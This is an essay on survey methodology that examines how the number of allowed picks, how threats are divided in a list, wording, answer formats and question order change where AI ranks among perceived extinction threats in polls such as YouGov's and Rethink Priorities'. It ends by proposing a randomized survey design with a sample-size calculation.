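When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Concern about misuse makes it harder to rank AI against older threats, because the categories overlap. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could tell Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival, but pick "a pandemic" from YouGov's list.

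## How the question and the list of options change AI's place

Surveys that rank AI differently usually also differ in their question, list of options, date and sample, so comparing them can suggest that the form of the question matters but not how much. An experiment can measure the effect by giving different questions to randomly chosen parts of one sample. Researchers have run very few such experiments on threats of extinction, but many on other subjects, such as car repairs and the weather. Those results help show which differences between the AI surveys could come from the question alone.

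### The number of choices

The number of threats a pollster lets people pick can change AI's rank even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people compare nuclear war, climate change and AI. Sixty think nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction, forty think climate change is, and all of them put AI second. As the table shows, AI comes last with no picks if each person can choose one threat, and first with 100 picks if each person chooses two.

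| Picks allowed | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 40 | 0 | 3rd of 3 |
| Two | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1st of 3 |

Nobody's opinion differs between the two rows. AI goes from last place to first only because the second question records people's second choices.

Extra picks can also lower AI's rank. Suppose instead that 40 people rank AI first and 60 rank it last, with both groups evenly split on whether nuclear war or climate change is the greater threat. If each person picks one threat, AI leads with 40 picks, and nuclear war and climate change get 30 each. If each person picks two, AI still gets 40, but the others get 80 each, so AI comes last. Extra picks raise the rank of a threat that many people place just below their top choice, and lower the rank of one that people either put first or hardly fear.

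In April 2023, AI was much closer to the first case. If YouGov's 46% and Rethink Priorities' 4% hold for the same population, at least 42% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity but did not consider it the likeliest cause of extinction. YouGov's question about likelihood makes a fairer comparison, because Rethink Priorities also asked about likelihood. On that question, 44% thought extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, so on the same assumption at least 40% thought it somewhat likely but did not put AI first.

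A rough calculation shows how much of AI's drop from 44% to 4% could come just from limiting people to one pick. Suppose people had to pick one of the five threats that appear on both lists, and chose at random among those they considered likely. Each threat's expected share would be roughly its share of all the "likely" ratings. The five ratings add up to 273%, so AI would get 44/273, or 16%. The last column leaves out the 10% of Rethink Priorities' respondents who chose none of the five.

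| | At least somewhat likely, YouGov (%) | Share if people picked at random (%) | Share of actual picks, Rethink Priorities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 70 | 26 | 47 |
| A pandemic | 56 | 21 | 9 |
| Climate change | 53 | 19 | 30 |
| An asteroid impact | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 44 | 16 | 4 |

The limit alone would therefore cut AI's share from 44% to about 16%. The rest of the drop suggests that people who considered AI likely usually thought another threat was more likely. The same was true of pandemics, which came second of the five when people rated each threat but fourth when they had to choose. The two polls had different respondents and wording, so the split of the drop between the two causes is approximate.

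### How the list divides the threats

YouGov's poll of April 2023 listed nuclear weapons and world war separately, and AI came fifth of nine threats with 46%. If the two had been combined, AI would have come fourth of eight, still with 46%. In a rating question, splitting an entry can change the ranks of the others even if their ratings stay the same.

When respondents can choose only one threat, splitting a threat into two options also divides its votes. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 42% chose nuclear war and 27% chose climate change. If the survey had listed deliberate and accidental nuclear war separately, and the nuclear votes had divided evenly, each would have had 21%, and climate change would have come first, with AI still last.

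When people can choose up to three threats from a list, similar entries can use up their choices. YouGov's British list had five entries for dangers from nature or the environment (climate change, asteroids, seismic events, bees and solar flares) but only one for AI, so someone who mainly feared nature could use all three choices on those dangers. Chapman University's 2026 survey favoured AI instead, because it included at least five kinds of harm from AI.

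Splitting can also change how likely a danger seems. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published in 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The researchers used trees that showed why a car might fail to start, with four to eight branches such as a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". When they presented one branch as two, people judged that cause more important. Adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects.

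The researchers also tested what happens when causes are missing. They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and to divide them among the branches. One group saw a tree with seven main branches, and another saw a tree without three of them. The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only about half and assigned the rest to causes still on the tree. People who were not mechanics made a much larger error.

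A threat therefore gets more support when it is listed, and listed threats get more support when others are left out. Rethink Priorities' list left out world war, infertility, an act of God and the dying out of the bees. If people behave as they did with the fault trees, the five named threats, including AI, received some support that would otherwise have gone to the missing ones. AI still came last, so this effect cannot explain its low rank in this poll.

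### Starting from equal chances

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offered a more general explanation, which they called partition dependence. When people divide 100% probability among several possible events, they lean towards giving each the same chance. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", the equal chances that would be reasonable if they knew nothing, and then adjust too little for what they do know.

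A simple formula expresses the idea:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

Here n is the number of events, b is the probability that the person's knowledge supports, and w is the weight the answer gives to the equal starting point. Suppose someone's knowledge supports a 5% chance that AI would be the cause if humanity died out, and w is 0.25. With five causes on the list, the starting point is 20% and the answer is 8.75%. With ten causes and the same knowledge, the starting point is 10% and the answer falls to 6.25%. If the five-cause list splits AI into two equally likely entries, such as misuse of AI and loss of control over it, there are six causes, and the same knowledge gives the two AI entries a total of about 12%.

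Fox and Clemen found this bias towards equal chances in five studies. It affected people's estimates for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity, and it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Since most people know little about what could end humanity, the bias may be strong in surveys about extinction. But those surveys rarely ask people to divide 100% among causes, so this is an inference.

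Wording alone can also change how many possibilities people consider. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how probable it was that "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week", and others how probable it was that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". The two questions are equivalent, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday will be hotter or it won't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Across questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the second wording were exactly one divided by the number of possibilities, compared with 19% for the first. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant knowledge. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people gave a job applicant a median chance of 40% with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

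Those experiments used small groups of 20 to 74 people. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. They considered the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker, and they found no consistent support for one of the original questions or for the study in which people chose between bets. The peer-review organisation Peer Community In put the replication's statistical power above 95%, so its sample size is unlikely to explain the weaker results.

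YouGov's likelihood question resembles the first wording about Sunday, because AI either will or will not end humanity. Rethink Priorities' single-choice question resembles the second, because AI is one of several possible causes. If people start near one half in YouGov's question, even remote threats should get fairly high percentages, and the gaps between threats should be small. An alien invasion got 25%, and AI's 44% was well over half of the 70% for nuclear weapons. In the single-choice question, nuclear war got more than ten times AI's share. But limiting people to one pick also explains much of that contrast, and only an experiment could separate the two effects.

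### More detailed descriptions

A related theory concerns how fully a question describes each possibility. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has some strength of evidence behind it, called support. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Breaking a possibility into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts bring to mind things that the general description does not. Suppose AI has a support of 2 and all other causes together have 8. AI's judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. If a pollster splits AI into misuse and loss of control, and each part has a support of 1.5, AI's total becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the pollster splits the other causes instead and their total support rises to 10, AI falls to 2/12,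 or 17%.

In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, listing the specific possibilities within a hypothesis raised its judged probability, and doing the same for the alternatives lowered it, as the theory predicted. The theory also fits two results from earlier surveys. In 2018 Americans rated thirteen specific problems with AI as more likely than "harmful consequences of AI", and in April 2023 more people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause. But neither survey randomly varied how fully it described a danger, so the results may have other explanations.

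Researchers disagree about why people give too little weight to causes missing from a list. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations: that people do not think of causes they are not shown (availability), that they are unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), and that they trust the fault tree to be complete (credibility). It found that availability was a broad threat to judgments of likelihood and that ambiguity sometimes added to the problem. Fox and Clemen argued that such explanations were not enough, and that a tendency to give each option an equal chance also played a part.

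AI's place could depend on whether a poll offers a list, because some people may not think of AI until they see it there. Someone who fears a virus designed with AI may not know whether to choose AI or a pandemic. People may also assume that a pollster lists only serious threats, which would raise the ranking of a danger that sounds like science fiction more than that of one everybody already takes seriously.

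### Lists and open-ended questions

Removing the list of options can change answers far more than rearranging it. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 61.5% of Americans chose "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn to prepare them for life. Only 4.6% gave that answer when they had to come up with their own. In another comparison, people seldom mentioned the invention of the computer when asked to name important events of the twentieth century, although many chose it from a list.

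These large differences are for answers that people consider sensible but don't readily think of. A list makes less difference to answers that come easily to mind. The British surveys of extinction fit that pattern. In 2023, 17% picked AI from a list, and in 2024, 9% named it without one, while the other main threats made up about the same proportion of answers in both surveys. The list could easily explain all of the twofold difference for AI, which is small beside the thirteenfold difference in Schuman and Presser's experiment. But the surveys were also more than a year apart and used different samples, so the list may not be the only cause.

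Both forms of the question are useful because they measure different things. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found experimentally that answers given without a list do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. If so, AI's low share in Britain in 2024 means that most people had other dangers more firmly in mind. Its higher share on a list shows how many people consider AI a leading threat once they have compared it with the alternatives.

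### How the wording can reorder the answers

The wording of an open-ended question can also change a danger's rank. The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011). For decades pollsters had asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today, and hardly anyone mentioned the environment. Yeager and colleagues suspected that the question left out problems that were global, lay in the future or might still be averted. In September 2009 they randomly gave each of 906 American adults one of four open-ended versions of the question.

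The table gives the percentage whose first answer was about each subject. The last version also changed "important" to "serious".

| | Country, today | World, today | World, in future | World, in future, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy or unemployment | 49 | 32 | 21 | 10 |
| Global warming or the environment | 1 | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Peace or war in general | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
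| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Disease | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of global warming or the environment | joint 11th | joint 4th | 2nd | 1st |

All four groups answered in the same survey, so global warming and the environment rose from joint eleventh place to first without any change in public opinion. The 24-point difference between the first and last versions has a margin of error of about six points. The effect was nearly the same in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults (from 2% to 21%) and an online survey of 3,486 people (from 1% to 21%). In the online survey, changing only "important" to "serious" in the question about problems facing the country today left the environment at 1%, so that word probably did not cause the rise.

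The experiment did not cover AI, but the reasoning behind its last version applies to AI too. Yeager and colleagues expected that some people would call a problem extremely serious if nobody acted, yet believe that society would solve it. Someone who expects governments or companies to control AI may leave it out when a pollster asks what is most likely to cause extinction. The same person may put AI first when asked what would cause extinction if nothing were done. At least some people do expect AI to be controlled, since 8.8% of those who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023 gave the reason that humans would control AI. None of the main surveys of extinction threats includes questions about the danger both with and without preventive action.

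Nuclear weapons never got more than 3% in the 2009 experiment, even when the question was about the future of the world, yet nuclear war usually comes first or second in surveys about extinction. Americans may have feared it less in 2009, but the subject of the question probably matters more, because a problem can be serious for the world without being able to kill everyone. A low place for AI on a list of national problems is therefore weak evidence about its place as a threat to human survival.

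Small changes of wording do not always matter. In July 2018, 395 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, estimated the chance that humans would disappear within 50, 100 and 500 years. The survey randomly described this as humans "going extinct" or being "wiped out", and the answers did not differ significantly, although "wiped out" might suggest a sudden attack more than "extinct" does. Pollsters can probably compare results across the two phrases without worrying much about the difference.

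How a pollster describes AI may matter more. In early 2023 Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, describing it as computers that can think for themselves. Only 9% expected more good, while 41% expected more harm. In April Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine hostile machines, but its own question also offered more answer options between the extremes, so the difference can't be attributed to the description alone. Descriptions of AI also vary in the lists of threats, from "robots / artificial intelligence" in Britain to "AI and Big Data" in AXA's surveys, and no known study has tested how this affects AI's rank.

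### The time limit

The 2018 survey asked everyone about all three periods, in random order. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 and 20% for 500. A constant risk that adds up to 5% in a century would give about 2.5% in 50 years and 23% in 500, fairly close to those answers. People evidently take the length of the period into account when they have several to compare. They might do so less if they saw only one.

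A time limit changes how likely extinction seems, but it changes AI's rank only if it affects AI differently from other threats. In theory, a short limit should move AI up relative to asteroids, because the risk from asteroids is spread thinly over millions of years, while the risks from AI depend on what people build in the coming decades. The surveys provide little sign of this. Asteroids were six points ahead of AI in YouGov's likelihood question, which had no time limit. Asteroids and other cosmic events were 16 points ahead in Rethink Priorities' British survey, which set a limit of 100 years. The surveys covered different countries and used different forms of question, so the comparison can't rule out an effect.

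### What "how concerned" means

YouGov's question about concern doesn't define concern, so the ranking of threats should depend on how people interpret the word. If they report how likely they think a threat is, the ranking by concern should match the ranking by likelihood. If they report how terrible the outcome would be, about the same share of people should be concerned about each threat, since every question is about the end of the human race. If they report how anxious they feel, the ranking should depend on what they have been thinking about.

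YouGov's results match neither of the first two patterns. AI came fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood, and its share was 21 points higher than an alien invasion's. Some respondents may have used one meaning and some another. Critics of the question predicted that it would slightly raise reported concern, because people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction could still say they were very concerned to express how bad it would be.

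Rethink Priorities tried to measure anxiety more directly by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Because the question covered any negative effect, worry about extinction was presumably rarer. That makes it hard to read YouGov's 46% as a measure of active fear. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely related to worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested as a reason that losing a job might be easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

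As with AI, people have worried little from day to day about older threats such as nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what people thought about nuclear war. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Most Americans did not expect to survive such a war. When asked about their feelings, people reported fear and worry. Yet they seldom thought about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it. Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who knew she had a one-in-three chance of dying but rarely worried about it.

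Nuclear war has topped most surveys of extinction threats. People can rank a danger first without worrying about it daily, and Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had no comparable figures for worry about issues other than AI. AI might rank higher or lower by daily worry than by perceived likelihood, but to find out, a pollster would have to ask about several threats in the same way.

### Earlier questions

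Schuman and Presser warned that question order can have very large effects that are hard to predict. Yeager and colleagues heeded this warning in their telephone survey. They asked everyone both versions of the question but analysed only the version each person heard first, so that one answer could not influence the next.

Most surveys about AI lack this protection. Question order differed between YouGov's two American list surveys of 2025, and between its two polls of April 2023, but each pair also differed in other ways, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of order.

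YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in AI development in both polls of April 2023. In the first, 69% supported a pause. In the second, YouGov moved the question after those about extinction, and 61% of the people who saw the original wording supported it. The new order probably did not cause the fall, since questions about the end of humanity might be expected to raise support. The first poll took place shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, which suggests that support fell because news coverage faded. The exact wording seems to have mattered less here than the circumstances of the poll, because the eight-point fall was larger than any difference between the three wordings that YouGov tested at random in the second poll.

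### Percentages and odds

Of all the features of a question, the answer format has the largest known effect on estimates of extinction risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated the risks to humanity this century. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The table gives the median estimates.

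| | Extinction by 2100 from any cause (%) | Extinction by 2100 from AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 3 |
| College graduates | 5 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 1 | 0.38 |

The institute then questioned people from the same public sample again, this time giving them examples of low-probability events and asking for odds instead of a percentage. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The superforecasters had put the chance at 1%, so the public's estimate went from five times theirs to 150,000 times lower.

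A reader commenting online on the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, attributed the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who see a percentage scale may think in terms of 1 to 99, while people who see examples of very rare events may give a very small number. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The second survey both gave examples and asked for odds, so it can't show which mattered more. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. Many may have no belief more exact than "very unlikely", which they write as 1% on one scale and as one in several million on the other.

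The 2018 survey supports this. When people typed in the chance of extinction within 50 years, 34% entered 0% and 19% entered 1%, while only 5% entered a number between the two. In the comments, about 49 of the 395 participants wrote that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Yet participants' median confidence in their 50-year estimate was 80 out of 100. People can evidently be sure that something is very unlikely without having a particular number in mind.

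The answer options can have a similar effect. The social scientist Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys in 2017 that offered eighteen possible chances of extinction within 50 years, six of them below 1%. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, even between samples of more than 200 people who saw the same wording. In 2013 Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They labelled their lowest option, 1%, "no chance, almost no chance" and a chance of 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". They found that 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, which had no such labels. The samples were very different, but labels like these would tend to push answers upwards.

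These effects change the size of the estimates. The ranking would stay the same if the format changed every threat's estimate by the same factor, but it may affect some threats more than others. Whole percentages are too coarse to separate small risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand from AI and one in a million from an asteroid would round both to 0%, and the two threats would tie. If they could answer in odds, they would put AI far ahead. A percentage scale could therefore hide differences between threats near the bottom of a list, where AI has often been.

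People also misjudge the frequency of dangers they know much better. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is a study of how often people think various causes of death occur. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which makes dangers look more alike than they are. They also exaggerated some causes compared with others that were equally frequent, which changes the order in a way the first error alone would not. Related research found that people tend to overestimate causes of death that get disproportionate news coverage. A burst of news about AI could therefore raise its rank even if people learned nothing new about the danger.

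### An experiment to separate the effects

The most informative next survey would put the main forms of question to one sample at the same time. A pollster could randomly divide respondents into seven groups. Six would see a list of threats. Two of these groups would rate each threat, two would choose one, and two would choose up to three. Within each pair, one group's list would treat nuclear war and world war as separate threats, and the other's would combine them. The seventh group would see no list and would name three threats in their own words.

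Everything else would have to be identical. The pollster would ask all seven groups about the likelihood of human extinction within 100 years, because asking some groups about concern would again confuse concern with likelihood. The question would come first in the questionnaire. The pollster would also shuffle the list for each respondent, because the order of the options may affect answers (Kalton and Schuman, 1982, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*).

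At the end, everyone could rank the same list of threats from most to least likely. The researchers could then calculate what each person would have picked with one choice or three, and compare this with what people in the other groups picked. A close match would mean that the limit on picks explains the difference, while a poor match would suggest another cause, such as unused picks or careless answers. Further groups could test odds against percentages, or concern against likelihood.

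The survey would not need to be unusually large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 95% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a difference as large as the one between AI's 9% and 17% in Britain, that is 273 people per group. Weighting reduced the effective size of YouGov's 2025 samples by about two fifths, and allowing for the same loss raises the number to about 455 per group, or nearly 3,200 in all. A difference as small as the one between 12% and 16% would require about 13,700. YouGov's first poll of April 2023 had 20,810 respondents, enough for either, but gave them all the same question about AI and none about any other threat.
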